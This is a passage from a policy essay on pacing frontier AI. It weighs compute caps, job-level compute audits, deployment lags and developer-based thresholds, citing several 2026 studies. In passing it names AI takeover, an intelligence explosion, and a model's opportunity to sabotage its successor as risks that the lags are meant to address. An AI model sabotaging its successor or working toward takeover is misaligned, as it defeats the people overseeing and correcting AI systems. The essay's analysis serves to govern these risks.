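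Once developers reach the milestone, the regulator would raise the limit by a small step, to release any overhang gradually.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A layered rule will still delay some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the harm it would do, f the share of that harm a delay would prevent, and D the cost of the delay. Delaying is worthwhile if:

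p > D / (f × M)

If M is 100 times D and the delay would prevent all the harm, a regulator should delay any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the delay would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the chance has to be more than 10 percent. This is a reason to use layers. Registration is such a small burden that even a small chance of danger justifies it, while a halt needs better evidence.

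The formula also fits the disagreement over how low to set a compute cap. Someone who expects a missed model to lead to human extinction will give M an enormous value and so accept many needless delays.

How much harm a delay prevents depends on its timing and how people use it. The essay on slowing AI argues that preparation is most useful shortly before a dangerous ability appears, when researchers can study models close to the dangerous ones. A pause that ends too early could leave less time for this work if capabilities rebound as the dangerous period begins. The essay therefore argues for limits that regulators can tighten or relax, rather than a single pause.

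Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to study where the compute for safety research should come from. A company in the model divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. A regulator tries to make catastrophe less likely while limiting both the loss of services to customers and the delay to new capabilities. Shifting compute from customers to safety research, with larger shifts early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent if it is 75 percent at full speed, and to 14 percent if it is 25 percent. Of the rules Gan tested, those that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

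In this model, nearly all the benefit comes from the extra safety research and very little from the delay. This result depends on assumptions about how much a given amount of compute can improve safety, which nobody has measured well. But it suggests that a regulator should not count on a halt to reduce risk unless the developer uses the time for safety work.

The delay could also cost the United States some of its lead over China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the country can accept this loss because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, not being a few months ahead in research. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack also considers how this argument could fail, for example if export controls on chips don't work. If he is right, D is smaller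 than opponents of pacing usually assume.

### Capping research compute

The layered rule does not limit the research that makes the next run more efficient. The essay on slowing AI puts final training runs at about a tenth of a company's research and development compute, though this rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. On that estimate, a rule about training runs would not cover about nine tenths of that compute.

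Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that pacing works much better if it slows this research as well as delaying training runs, because that limits the overhang. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a specific way to do this. Each AI company would log every job on its chips, with details such as who started it, how long it ran and which data it used. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that do not. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

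In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. It also trains on the results of some of the customers' work, which brings the share that improves its models to 66 percent. Under a cap, it would move most of that compute to customers, safety research and protection against misuse. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly accelerating its own improvement) by a year. They say a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to set up something more durable.

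A research cap can apply without being triggered by any particular model. Lifland calls this unconditional pacing and gives the example of a 10 percent cap throughout the period when AI automates its own development. A company would not have to forecast whether Run B was dangerous or argue about whether Run C had produced a new model, because both runs would draw on the same research budget.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives a rough idea of the effect:

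software progress ∝ research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research compute from 66 to 15 percent would slow progress to (15/66)^0.45, or about 51 percent, of its original speed if labour stayed the same. But AI systems that do research also need compute, and if the cap cut labour by the same proportion, progress would slow to about 23 percent. The actual effect would probably be somewhere in between, since human researchers would keep working.

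The cap's main weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they acknowledge many unclear cases. A company could label a capability experiment as safety research, or pay another company to run it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks such limits look fairly easy to game.

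In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) agree that the basic version of their audit could not withstand serious attempts to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, 40 percent more than the cap allows. They also want each report to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company does not count as capability research, so that outsiders can judge whether the company labeled them honestly.

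A percentage cap also gets looser as companies buy chips. A company that doubled its total compute every year would regain its earlier research compute in a little over two years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. The model assumes that AI cannot keep accelerating its own progress without more compute. Under this model, a fixed percentage would delay progress without permanently reducing its growth rate, because research compute would keep growing as fast as total compute. To avoid this, the essay on slowing AI proposes capping the absolute amount of research compute a company may use each year, which regulators could raise gradually.

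A research cap also does not prevent any particular training run. Under a 15 percent cap, a company with 100,000 H100 chips could use 15,000 of them for research. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would complete Run B in about 39 days. The company would have fewer chips for experiments during that time, but it could still build the model. The essay therefore adds a separate limit on the compute in any single run.

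### Keeping new models out of AI research

Another way to slow research is to restrict which models can do it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two versions. Under a lag, a company can use a model for AI research only if the model is at least a certain number of months old, or is no more capable than a model that old. A freeze bars every model above a set level of capability from AI research.

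If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the nine-month lag that Lifland and colleagues suggest would mean that the models doing a company's AI research had time horizons about a sixth as long as those of its newest models. The lag would also give people nine months to study a model before it had an opportunity to sabotage its successor, compared with 60 to 90 days under Amodei's proposed wait.

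The company would have to count a model's age from the end of its latest training. Otherwise, it could do Run C on a model from the previous year and use the result immediately.

Auditors can easily measure a model's age but not its use. Lifland points out that they would have to check every internal job to make sure none used a restricted model. They would also have to check that the company was not getting research help from a competitor's newer model, or from its own customers' use of one. The main practical weakness of an age limit is therefore that it needs the same compute audit as a research cap. The layered rule has much the same problem, because a developer could do a prohibited run on chips the auditors did not know about.

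elifland and romeo think a research cap is about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. The cap slows progress immediately, while the lag or freeze has more long-term benefits, so ideally they would use both. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute away from research.

The choice depends partly on what caused the recent acceleration. METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have bought more compute to test their extra ideas, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. By his formula, if using older models halved the available research labour, progress would slow to about 68 percent of its former speed. If he is right, capping compute looks more attractive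 than it does on METR's figures.

### Rules based on the developer

A rule can also cover developers based on their revenue, spending or total research compute, rather than on any one model. SB 53 already uses a $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties. A pacing law might cover all companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and require them to have all their new models tested or to keep their research compute under a cap. Companies know their budgets in advance, so they would know whether the law covered them, and large ones could not avoid it by using an efficient method like Run B or extra reinforcement learning like Run C.

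The essay on slowing AI recommends measuring research compute in operations, including those used in failed runs, on the grounds that spending is easier to manipulate. It also proposes taxing research compute at a rate that rises as a company approaches the cap, with an exemption for small companies. A company could get a higher cap by showing that it could manage faster progress safely. The tax would make the limit less abrupt than a single threshold, but would have less effect as AI research became more profitable, because companies would be willing to pay more.

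A company with a budget of $1.2 billion could try to escape the $1 billion threshold by splitting into two companies with $600 million each. Regulators can prevent this by adding together the budgets of companies with the same owners, as SB 53 does with revenue, but a looser partnership between separate companies would be harder to deal with.

More seriously, the rule would miss a small developer that used better methods to train a dangerous model on a modest budget. It would also hold back the leaders while smaller competitors caught up, partly by using published research. Regulators could lower the threshold as those competitors got closer, but they would then have more companies to audit, and the race would be closer.
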